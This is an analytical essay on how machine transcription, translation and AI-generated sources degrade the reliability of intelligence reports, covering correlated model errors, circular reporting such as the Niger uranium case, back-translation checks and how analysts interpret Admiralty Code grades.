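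The programs are still useful to an analyst who doesn't understand the language. The inequality concerns what a text contains, and this analyst gets nothing out of the original. For them, the recording has a ratio of 1 and the machine's sentence has a ratio of 4.2. A linguist would be much better, since they could bring the ratio back to 16, but using the three layers is still much better than leaving the recording unheard.

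A program can also add information from outside the message. A speech recogniser whose vocabulary includes the names of local ships may transcribe one correctly where an untrained listener would not, and a search tool may find a second report. This is consistent with the inequality, since the extra information did not come from the message. But it makes grading harder, because the analyst may attribute the added information to the sender.

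### When nobody knows the error rates

The arithmetic treats a message as a single yes-or-no claim. It assumes that a and b do not change from layer to layer or depend on whether the convoy has left, and that one program's mistakes do not make the next program's more likely. The last assumption often fails, because a thick accent or rare dialect is hard for both the recogniser and the translator. Errors then cluster in some messages, while others come through intact.

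The most doubtful assumption is that the analyst knows a and b. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) study what happens without it in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*. In their model, independent sources send yes-or-no signals along chains of relays, and each relay may flip a signal in either direction. The chance of hearing "yes" differs depending on whether the claim is true or false, and each relay multiplies that difference by one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the convoy example this factor is a − b, or 0.9, so the difference shrinks from 75 percentage points to 55 over three layers.

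A listener who knows the error rates can make up for this with more sources. The number needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain, to very roughly 2 times as many for three layers like these and 8 times as many for ten. But if the listener is even slightly unsure how the two error rates compare, adding sources no longer works once the chains are long enough. If most messages say the convoy left, either it left or the relays tend to add false reports of departures, and more messages of the same kind can't show which.

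Jackson and colleagues prove this for very long chains, but with only three layers an analyst can still learn something despite the uncertainty. Even so, their result is a reason not to read too much into a large number of machine-processed reports, even before allowing for programs that make the same mistakes. It is also a reason to record how many layers each report has passed through, since they point out that a listener who can tell how far messages have travelled can learn more about the error rates.

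### What repeated processing does in practice

The formula predicts that most of the damage happens early and that losses then slow down. Several experiments have passed text through language models far more times than any agency would, and the pattern usually holds, although the details differ from the formula in important ways.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts), and another model scored how many of the original facts survived. Facts disappeared slowly when the other language was French and several times faster when it was Thai, probably because the models were trained on less Thai text. One text translated through Thai began as a story about a lorry driver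 fined after his load fell on a bend. By the tenth round it was about a fined bus, and by the hundredth it was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

Chains that passed through several languages and models did even worse. With four intermediate languages, the factual score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred, so nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. In the Thai chains, pairing the weaker model with the stronger one gave results between those of the two models used alone. These models were small and are now old. A current model would lose much less per round, though the contrast between French and Thai probably still applies to languages with little online text.

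Losses can also stop. With the temperature set almost to zero, the French chains lost a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar over 15 rounds of paraphrasing. The models settled into a few recurring versions, and changing the prompt or the model had little effect on this pattern. A steady text can still be wrong, because if the first round dropped "may", later rounds will quite reliably keep repeating "left".

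Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured which details survive. They wrote a 195-word news story containing 26 marked details and passed it through 100 steps, repeating the process 100 times. At each step, they prompted Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Within 20 steps about 9 details were left, and the number barely changed after that. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedged phrases were gone after one step. Quotations and percentages lasted one to three steps. The three layers of the convoy message would be enough to remove most of what an analyst uses for grading.

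A final instruction to present the story to a human reader recovered almost no lost details, with the average going from 8.7 to 8.8, as the data processing inequality would suggest. The instruction to pass on the important parts encourages cutting details, so a chain of faithful translations should keep more.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners that differed only in how certain they sounded. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all converged on about 4.4 after 100 relays, so tentative texts became firmer and dogmatic ones milder. This qualifies the finding that summaries mostly strengthen claims, because here the direction of change depended on how certain the text sounded at first. A grader therefore can't tell from the tone of the final text how sure the original source was.

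### Rare, large failures

The formula gives every message the same small chance of damage at each layer, but Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found a less regular pattern in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models documents from 52 kinds of work and asked for an edit followed by its reversal, such as splitting an accounts ledger into files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost 50 per cent of the content on average, and the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25 per cent.

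About 80 per cent of the loss came from a few bad round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, often between stretches with almost no damage. The first round trip alone caused such a failure in 6.5 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14 per cent with the other two models. Slightly lowering the grade of every processed report would therefore be a little too harsh on most and far too lenient on the few that were badly damaged. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

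Losses in these tests slowed but had not levelled off after 100 edits. Longer documents lost much more. Over 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91 per cent of a document of 1,000 tokens and 60 per cent of one ten times as long. Giving four of the models tools to read, write and run code, as an AI agent would have, made their results 6 points worse on average. The tasks are harder than translating a voice message, and models have improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT 4o preserved 15 per cent and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72 per cent, so models released since then may do better.

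Errors in agents also tend to show up late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the original mistake usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. A coding mistake can make software stop working, but dropping a "may" from a transcript causes no such visible failure, so an analyst who doubts the final brief should start with the recording and work forwards.

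### Fewer layers or better ones

If each layer adds errors, one program that goes straight from foreign speech to English text should beat a transcriber followed by a translator. The evidence is mixed. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that the best direct systems beat the chain on Nigerian languages, and attributes this to transcription errors growing worse in translation. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports that a direct model scored 0.880 for translation into English on an automatic quality measure, against 0.861 for a chain of two programs and 0.852 for a chain of three. Those systems used different models, however, so the number of layers may not explain the difference.

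Other comparisons favour the chain. In *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025), Whisper followed by a translation program beat the direct models from English to German. *PiDA* (2026) notes that chains often match or outperform direct systems. However, the Vietnamese chains it tested scored 7 to 11 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, when translating machine transcripts instead of accurate ones.

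*From Sound to Sense* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. The task was to find the right object in a satellite image from a spoken description. With a poor recogniser, the chain scored 9 points below a direct model. With nearly perfect transcripts, it was right 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the best direct model and 81.0 per cent for typed text. In the formula, a layer with *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0 barely lowers reliability. The number of programs in a path is therefore a poor guide to its reliability unless the analyst also knows how well each one handles that language and that kind of recording.

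These scores don't measure one drawback of direct systems for intelligence work. A chain produces a transcript in the original language, which a linguist can compare with the recording in a minute or two. A direct system goes straight from the sound to an English sentence, so if it drops the "may", there is no transcript to show where the word was lost.

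## When two reports share one machine

An analyst who doubts a report usually looks for another one to confirm it. Under the Admiralty Code, the new report gets a 1 for credibility if it certainly "originates from another source", as *STANAG 2511* puts it. This condition concerns where the information began, so two people who watched a quay from different windows satisfy it even if the same program translated both their accounts.

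### Two recordings, one translator

Suppose a second voice message, in the same dialect, comes from a fisherman who does not know the sender near the port. The agency's program translates both messages as "the convoy left the port".

A program tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas a tired typist makes different ones each time. If a program confuses a dialect's verb for "loaded" with the verb for "left", it will do so for everyone who uses that verb. Two people describing the same harbour on the same evening may well both use it, so their reports could contain the same error.

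Say there is a 5 per cent chance that the program has such a fault, in which case both English texts report a departure whatever the two people said. Otherwise both messages pass through unchanged. As before, each person reports a departure 80 per cent of the time if it happened and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. A single text then says "left" with these probabilities:

if the convoy left: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81

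if it did not: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

The likelihood ratio is 8.3. If the two texts could only go wrong separately, the analyst could multiply their ratios and get 69. Because they share the fault, the probabilities that both say "left" are:

if the convoy left: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.658

if it did not: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0524

The likelihood ratio for the pair is 12.6. An analyst who began at a probability of 20 per cent would be at 68 per cent after one text and 76 per cent after both. Two independent texts would have justified 95 per cent. The fisherman's message multiplies the odds by only 1.5, whereas an independent text would multiply them by 8.3.

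Better sources would not help much. Two honest people both report a false departure about once in 400 times, but the fault occurs once in 20, so it accounts for nearly all of the 0.0524. The ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20, no matter how many people send messages or how reliable they are.

Unanimity can count against the claim. Each person misses one departure in five, so ten people would all report a real one only about 11 per cent of the time. If all ten texts say "left", the ratio falls to 3.0. The analyst should be much more confident in the claim if two of the ten do not mention a departure, because in this example the fault would have put one into every text. Real faults may affect only some ways of phrasing the news.

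### A second model as a check

The obvious response is to give the fisherman's message to another company's model. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models with no obvious connection. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would choose them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a human comparison for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect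 match), whereas human forecasters usually score between 0.1 and 0.3.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With an average correlation of ρ, n judges carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

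n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three judges therefore count as about 1.4. Ten weaker judges, with a correlation of 0.21, count as about 3.5.

Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

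Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers read the verdicts of open models from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. An agency choosing a checker should probably care more about its accuracy on the dialect in question than about who made it.

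The same formula shows how a second program would affect the convoy case. The table assumes each program has a 5 per cent chance of the fault. The two middle correlations come from tests of judging rather than translation, so they only illustrate the effect.

| Correlation between the programs' faults | Chance that both have the fault | Ratio for two texts | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
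| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 69 | 95% |
| 0.26 (different families, Gorbett and colleagues) | 1.5% | 32 | 89% |
| 0.56 (three leading models, Hossain and colleagues) | 2.9% | 20 | 83% |
| 1 (the same program) | 5% | 12.6 | 76% |

The direct evidence on translation is more encouraging. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four leading models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. In 132 of the 150 passages with a known major error, only one model made such an error. In one passage, Māra's daughters promise their father that they will tie up the man he is grieving over, but one model had them threaten to tie up their father. A second model's translation would expose an error like that.

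The result may be worse for an analyst than it looks, for two reasons. The panel of three other models judged only translations that differed greatly from published human ones, so 322 of the 600 versions of those 150 passages went unjudged. English translations of these scriptures are also online, so the models may have been trained on them, which is unlikely for a fisherman's voice message.

A second model is therefore more useful when it disagrees. Two different translations are a reason to consult a linguist, while two identical ones should raise confidence only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues add a simple test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The analyst asks the checker whether the message says the convoy left, and separately whether it says the convoy stayed. A checker that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. The test misses a checker that accepts the false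 version and rejects the true one, because those answers are also consistent with each other.

### Translating back

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back, to check whether the meaning has changed. In the Kansas car search, Google's Spanish translation came back as "Can I find the car", which would have alerted the trooper to the error. The check is harder for an analyst reading foreign messages, because the back-translation is in a language the analyst cannot read, so software has to compare it with the original.

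Translating a text back into its original language may not reveal an error. If a dialect word can mean either "left" or "is about to leave", a program may wrongly translate it as "left" and then translate that back into the same dialect word, so the result matches the original. The program may also correct an error when translating back, because it tends to write what such texts usually contain.

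*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured such repairs. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals translated into 24 languages, then had a small language model translate the text back into English. One type of error weakened "must" to "should" or "may", a change close to the one that damaged the convoy message. The back-translations revealed 94 per cent of those errors at first. After Oksanen trained the model further on the manufacturer's own manuals, that share fell to 30 per cent, even though the model's translation scores had risen. The model had learned the manuals' usual wording and restored it. An agency that trains a translation model on its own past reports could expect a similar drop.

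The same small model did better when Oksanen trained it to read both versions together and report differences. Excluding those that removed a condition, it caught 90 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 67 per cent for the trained back-translator. But most of its alerts on real Finnish text were false.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that back-translation scores ranked six models almost exactly as users did (a correlation of 0.94). It also found that leading models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduced awkward wording instead of smoothing it over. These findings are compatible with Oksanen's result, since earlier work that Oksanen reviews found that back-translation scores track human ratings well for whole systems but poorly for single sentences. An agency could use back-translation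 to choose a translator, but shouldn't use it to verify the convoy sentence.

Back-translation can still help sort a backlog. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) translated 3,000 English versions back into Pali. Reviewing the worst-scoring fifth would have caught 67 per cent of the major errors. But the sample contained unusually many risky passages, and a simpler score that needed no back-translation did about as well.

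### Uranium from Niger

Analysts were counting one source as several long before they used translation programs. This is called circular reporting, and the best-known case preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Between October 2001 and March 2002 the CIA issued three reports about a deal for Niger to supply Iraq with uranium. All three came from the same foreign intelligence service, which the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* describes as widely reported to be Italian. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report of a signed agreement. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that a former Italian spy, Rocco Martino, was trying to sell. The State Department passed copies to several agencies.

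The papers were forgeries. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die* reviewed the seemingly independent reports and concluded that they all derived from information in Martino's documents. An American intelligence official described "the same bad information coming in different doors". In February 2003, American officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that "two streams of reporting" pointed to Niger, but admitted that they could not confirm them, according to a declassified document that the Justice Department has published.

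Checks against evidence from outside the dossier discredited the story. Jacques Baute of the IAEA searched Google and found that a letter dated 2000 cited Niger's constitution of 1965, although the country had changed its constitution in 1999. An American defence attaché visited a warehouse in Benin that supposedly held barrels of uranium for Iraq and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton.

Whether Britain had separate evidence remains disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported that Lord Butler's official inquiry found the government had intelligence from "several different sources" and called it credible. Martino said that Italy's spy service had sent the dossier to the British. Britain refused to give the CIA its raw intelligence, so the Americans could not check whether those sources led back to the same papers.

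### When AI text becomes a source

Circular reporting of this kind no longer requires a forger. Suppose a shipping blog publishes an AI tool's answer that a convoy has left port, and a week later another tool finds the blog and cites it. The analyst now has a second text with its own wording, address and date. It reports the departure only because the first answer did, so it should not change the odds that the convoy left. The Niger cables at least recorded that a foreign service had supplied the story, whereas a blog post may not disclose that an AI tool wrote it.

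*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI generated about 16 per cent of the sources that AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. The figure depends on telling machine writing from human writing, which is difficult, but even half that rate would affect many answers.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company launched in October 2025, is a documented example. According to Masnick and Moody's *grokipedia*, it started as a copy of Wikipedia, and AI then generated more material. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* relays a report that ChatGPT, Perplexity, and Google's and Microsoft's assistants were all citing it, though it remained a minor source. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that ChatGPT allegedly used its content without listing it as a source. An analyst who asks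 several assistants the same question might therefore get matching answers that all rest on one AI-written page. Even if Wikipedia agreed, Grokipedia might simply have copied the passage from it. Grokipedia also largely stopped accepting updates in April 2026, so its mistakes may remain after other sources have corrected them.

### What counts as a separate path

An analyst can test a proposed confirmation by asking which mistakes it could share with the first report. For the sentence "the convoy left the port", the answers are roughly these:

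| What the analyst adds | Mistakes it could share with the sentence |
|---|---|
| Another run of the same program on the same recording | The sender's and nearly all of the program's |
| Another company's program on the same recording | The sender's and some of the program's |
| The fisherman's message through the same program | The program's |
| A linguist who listens to the sender's recording | The sender's |
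| A web page or AI answer that repeats the report | All of them |
| A satellite image of the berths, read by a person | None, if the image is genuine and correctly dated |

The table assumes that the fisherman saw the harbour himself. If he heard the news from the sender, his message also shares the sender's mistakes.

Having a linguist check just one of the two recordings can greatly strengthen the evidence. With both messages machine-translated, the combined ratio was 12.6. If the linguist confirms that the speaker said "left", that message regains its full ratio of 16. The other keeps its 8.3, and the analyst can multiply the two to get 133 because the linguist does not share the program's fault. That raises the belief from 76 to 97 per cent. The linguist should listen to the recording before seeing the English, since strong expectations can also mislead a human translator, as they did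 over the Gulf of Tonkin.

Imagery avoids the language problem, but it has to bear on the claim, which the photograph at Beitar Illit did not. A picture of six empty berths would be evidence that the ships had gone. If the analyst gives a language model both the picture and the sentence and asks whether they match, the model may report a departure only because the sentence mentions one. The person reading the image should count the ships first.

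## How well people grade sources and notice machine errors

Each of these checks ends with a person deciding how much weight to give a grade, a translation or a warning. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how well people do this. The early subjects were American officers using the Admiralty Code, and more recent ones include analysts who sort messages in languages they cannot read.

### Whether people judge the letter and the number apart

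Doctrine asks for two separate judgements, but in practice the letter and the number tend to match. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an Army field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) looked at the grades on incoming reports. Staff could choose among 36 letter-number pairs, but the six matching ones (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6) made up 87 per cent of the grades, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Some matching is to be expected, because good sources tend to send true reports, but when about three graded reports in four are B2, the grade can't help a reader choose among them.

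Samet then tested what officers believed about the link, using 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, who did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted half of a grade and estimated what was missing. Given a source rated B, for example, they estimated the chance that the missing number was a 4. Ten captains answered as if the letter gave no clue to the number, which is how the Army's field manual describes the scales. The other 27 expected the two to match, so they thought a C most likely went with a 3. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the letter and the number independently.

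Samet considered this reasonable. If an analyst knows nothing else about an item, the best estimate of its truth is how often the source has been right. But the number is supposed to add something to the letter. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite research from 1978 suggesting that people who assign grades use the letter as a cue for the number, and not the other way round. In the convoy example, the sender's good record would then improve both the letter and the number, so the analyst would count the sender's reputation twice and ignore the translation program.

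### What a grade means to different readers

Samet also asked the captains how likely a reported attack was to happen if the report carried a given grade. These are their average answers for nine of the 25 pairs.

| | A (completely reliable) | C (fairly reliable) | E (unreliable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed by other sources) | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 (improbable) | 38% | 25% | 14% |

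The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but disagreed about the probability each grade implied. When Samet compared their rankings of all 25 pairs, the average correlation between two captains was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Estimates for "fairly reliable" on its own ran from 40 to 80 per cent, as did those for "possibly true". These extremes correspond to odds of 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, so two officers could differ sixfold in the odds they took from the same grade.

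The number affected the captains' estimates much more than the letter did, with a one-step drop in the number lowering them about as much as a two-step drop in the letter. In another task, the captains had to say which of two camps the enemy would attack when two reports disagreed, such as an A3 report naming one camp and a C1 report naming the other. They chose the camp named in the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

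Kelly and colleagues found a much weaker preference. They tested 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw a grade without a report and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate than A5. They rated A3 about as accurate as C1, and C5 about as accurate as E3.

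The gap may exist because Samet's captains had a story about an attack to think about, which Kelly and colleagues suggest could have led them to consider other things. The label for 1 may also matter. Samet's captains read "Confirmed by other sources", which is a strong reason to believe a report, while the later participants read NATO's newer "Completely credible", which is only an opinion.

The analysts' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts rated A5 above E1, but they rated E1 above A5 for accuracy. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" evidently made people think of the source. The public showed the same tendency in two of the three comparisons. An analyst who is asked on a form how far to trust a translated message may therefore rate the sender instead. Asking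 how likely the English sentence is to be accurate seems safer.

### Whether a reader gives the same answer twice

Samet's captains were fairly consistent over the two weeks. Those who favoured the number in the first session tended to favour it in the second (a correlation of 0.74), and their average probabilities did not shift significantly. Officers in general are probably less consistent, because Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 who attended both sessions for giving incoherent answers. The captains were also less consistent between tasks. According to Kelly and colleagues, in a third of cases a captain's choice between two reports did not follow from the probabilities that captain had given to the reports' grades.

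As one might expect, people appear to read a grade such as A5, whose letter and number point in opposite directions, less consistently than A1. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report two small experiments in which a total of 57 participants judged the same grades twice. The participants' two answers were closer together for A1 and E5 than for A5 and E1.

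Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, suspected a problem with the scoring formula used in the earlier work. It tended to give lower error scores to answers near either end of the scale, and people place A1 close to 100 and E5 close to 0. With a new formula, the 74 analysts were most consistent when they repeated their ratings of partly mismatched pairs such as A3, and least consistent on matching pairs. The team then rescored the 2023 data with the new formula. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, the average error was 0.20 for partly mismatched pairs, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matching pairs.

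I would not conclude from this that A1 confuses people more than A5 does, because the new formula mildly penalises extreme answers.

A fairer comparison uses pairs that people place away from the ends of the scale. For these pairs, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may make readers somewhat less consistent, but the evidence is weak.

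Some analysts are more consistent than others. Those who changed their answers on one kind of pair also tended to change them on the other kinds, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.51. An agency could therefore test its staff and assign grading to the most consistent people.

### Whether to blame the scales or the people

More than 80 per cent of the captains in Samet's study blamed any problems on officers' inability to assess and interpret the ratings, not on the code's scales. If they were right, better instructions should help.

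Baker and Mace tested this in a follow-up to the field exercise by comparing the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's approved answers. The officers differed from the school about 15 per cent of the time on the letter and 49 per cent on the number. A flow diagram that led them to a grade through simple questions didn't improve the results. Experience didn't help much either. In Samet's quiz on the wording of the scales, captains who had used them before filled in 71 per cent of the blanks correctly, against 55 per cent for the others. In the experiments by Kelly and colleagues, analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, although only 13 per cent of the public had come across the scales.

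The newsletter pangearesearch defends the code because a reader who sees B2 knows, before reading the report, that the source has a strong record, that the item fits other reporting and that nobody has independently confirmed it. This helps someone with hundreds of reports to sort, and the captains' agreement on the order of the grades supports the argument. It is weaker for anyone who needs to know how likely a particular item is to be true.

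Samet blamed the scales, mainly because they use words where readers need quantities. Each scale also has only five usable levels, and F and 6 let an analyst avoid judging a difficult case. Samet questioned the top number as well, since a few sources could confirm one another on something highly improbable. Irwin and Mandel object that NATO's standard does not separate primary from secondary sources, which training in the present scales would not fix. They have drawn up a list of questions that analysts could routinely ask about an item. The failure of the flow diagram is a reason for caution about how much such a list would achieve, though the diagram's questions only led officers to the same 36 grades.

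The officers' trouble with the number matters more than their trouble with the letter when they grade machine-processed text, because they can record a suspected translation error only in the number.

### Reading a translation without the original

Before grading a translated item, an analyst has to decide whether to believe the translation. Marianna Martindale's doctoral dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad* (2024), examines how people who don't know the source language make that decision. Martindale first compared older statistical translation programs with early neural ones and found the neural programs more often produced fluent text that did not convey the original meaning. Adapting a program to the subject matter reduced these errors.

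Martindale then studied what makes a translation believable to such readers. Fluency accounted for most of their judgements, and plausibility also played a part. "The convoy left the port" is both fluent and plausible, so readers may believe it even if it is wrong. Clumsy wording can also make them distrust a translation that is essentially right.

For *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) recruited 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency who regularly sort machine-translated material in languages they know barely or not at all. The analysts read 61 Persian comments from Iranian news sites, about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. They marked each comment "Relevant" or "Nothing to Report", identified the party it was about and whether it was for or against that party, and rated their own confidence. Two Persian linguists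 had supplied the correct answers from the original text.

Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment, and their average accuracy was at least 70 per cent on every question. They were best at identifying the party, at nearly 80 per cent, probably because a name is easy to spot. They correctly judged whether the writer was for or against it 70.5 per cent of the time.

Translation quality made a fairly small difference to the analysts' accuracy. They judged the writer's attitude correctly 67.7 per cent of the time on translations the linguists had marked as potentially misleading, and 72.5 per cent of the time on adequate ones. They therefore got more than a quarter of these judgements wrong even with adequate translations, and a perfect warning about bad translations would not have prevented most of their mistakes. The comments were short, informal and often hard to follow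 without context.

The accuracy scores do not show how much intelligence the analysts lost, because they count both kinds of error equally. A false alarm wastes some of a human translator's time, but no translator ever sees a relevant comment marked "Nothing to Report".

### What a second translation added

The other 14 analysts saw side-by-side translations from two neural programs trained on different data. All the analysts did half the tasks with an extra translation from Motrans, an older program that works from dictionaries and rules. Its English is clumsy, but each word or phrase corresponds to something in the original.

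Martindale and Carpuat report their results as odds. The table applies those odds to a hypothetical analyst who judges relevance correctly 75 times in 100 when given one neural translation.

| Translations shown | Odds of a correct judgement | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One neural | 3 to 1 | 75 |
| One neural and Motrans | 4.5 to 1 | 82 |
| Two neural | 6.8 to 1 | 87 |
| Two neural and Motrans | 5.3 to 1 | 84 |

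A second neural translation would cut this analyst's errors roughly in half, though the true improvement in the odds could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.7 times. Adding Motrans as well brought no further gain, perhaps because people can't usefully compare three versions of a comment. Motrans did help analysts identify the right party, and six of them mentioned using it to spot keywords. No combination reliably improved their judgement of the writer's attitude.

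The test gave the extra translations a good chance to help. The researchers chose the comments so that each task had at least two with a potentially misleading main translation and an adequate second one, and at least two that Motrans translated adequately. In ordinary work, the programs would sometimes make the same error. The translations also predate today's language models. Even so, experiments in which working analysts do something close to their real job are rare, and 42 per cent of the analysts in this one said the tasks were about as difficult as usual.

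The second neural translation also made analysts more confident. Martindale and Carpuat do not consider this overconfidence, because confident answers were still correct more often than hesitant ones, but that argument seems incomplete to me.

Someone can be right more often when confident and still be too confident overall. After controlling for accuracy, answers from people with two translations had 2.9 times the odds of a higher confidence rating. The two groups were small and consisted of different people, so chance could have affected this estimate (the plausible range is 1.1 to 7.5).

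How safe the analysts felt did not closely match the measured benefit. Of the analysts, 73 per cent felt safe relying on a neural translation plus Motrans and 65 per cent on two neural translations, although the second pairing helped more with relevance. Fewer than half felt safe with any single program.

### Labels and confidence scores

Neither Kelly and colleagues nor Martindale and Carpuat tested a label saying that a text was AI-generated. Such a label would have been pointless in the translation study, because every analyst knew that a program had written the English. A warning helps readers pick out bad texts only if it appears more often on bad texts than on good ones. A label on all machine output appears equally often on both, so its likelihood ratio for identifying wrong outputs is 1.

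Such a label is more useful to readers who do not know that a machine was involved. An analyst who receives the convoy sentence in a finished brief may assume that a linguist translated it, and the label would be a reason to ask for the recording. An analyst who cannot get the recording can only ignore the label or reduce confidence in every labelled item by the same amount, which is too much for the sound translations and too little for the badly wrong ones.

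A confidence score is meant to help people tell correct machine output from errors. Martindale and Carpuat review the research and are sceptical of using such scores for translation. Scores can help people decide how far to trust an AI system, but experiments have also found that a wrong output may mislead people even when its score is low. A score for a whole sentence does not show which word is in doubt. Translation programs' scores also tend to match their real accuracy poorly unless developers train the programs specifically for this.

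Marking the doubtful words would be more helpful, but programs did this poorly in 2023, when the top scores in a contest for such systems were below 0.3. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors that a program flags with the share of its flags that are right. To illustrate a score of 0.3, suppose that 10 sentences in 100 contain a serious error and a program flags 10 sentences, 3 of them correctly. A flagged sentence then has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, so it is worth a linguist's time. But 7 of the 90 unflagged sentences are also wrong, or about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the program ran. A reader who treated unflagged sentences as safe would gain almost no protection and might stop checking.

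Showing the alternatives avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require the program to detect its own errors. Where a Persian word could mean either "who" or "when", Motrans prints "who/when". A translator that printed "left/may have left" would show the analyst exactly what is in doubt. Two complete translations also show this, but the reader has to find the difference, which Martindale and Carpuat warn could become difficult with long documents.

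### What a new mark would have to overcome

Some agencies may want to add a mark showing what a machine has done to a claim, but it would help only if people used it. In the field exercise by Baker and colleagues, fewer than half of the reports carried any grade. The reliability and credibility scales have been in use for some eighty years, yet only 62 per cent of the 74 analysts in the recent experiment said they were familiar with them, and a new mark would start with less recognition.

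Readers would also have to agree on roughly how much doubt the new mark expresses. In the earlier invented example, one program reduced an analyst's belief in the departure from 80 to 67 per cent, and three programs reduced it to 51. Going by the average answers of Samet's captains, the drop to 51 is a fall from about B2 (81 per cent) to between C3 (60) and D3 (48). The captains' estimates for a single letter or number typically varied by 9 to 16 percentage points around the average. If readers varied as much on the new mark, the 29-point drop from three programs would stand out, but the 13-point drop from one would be about the same size as the disagreement between readers.

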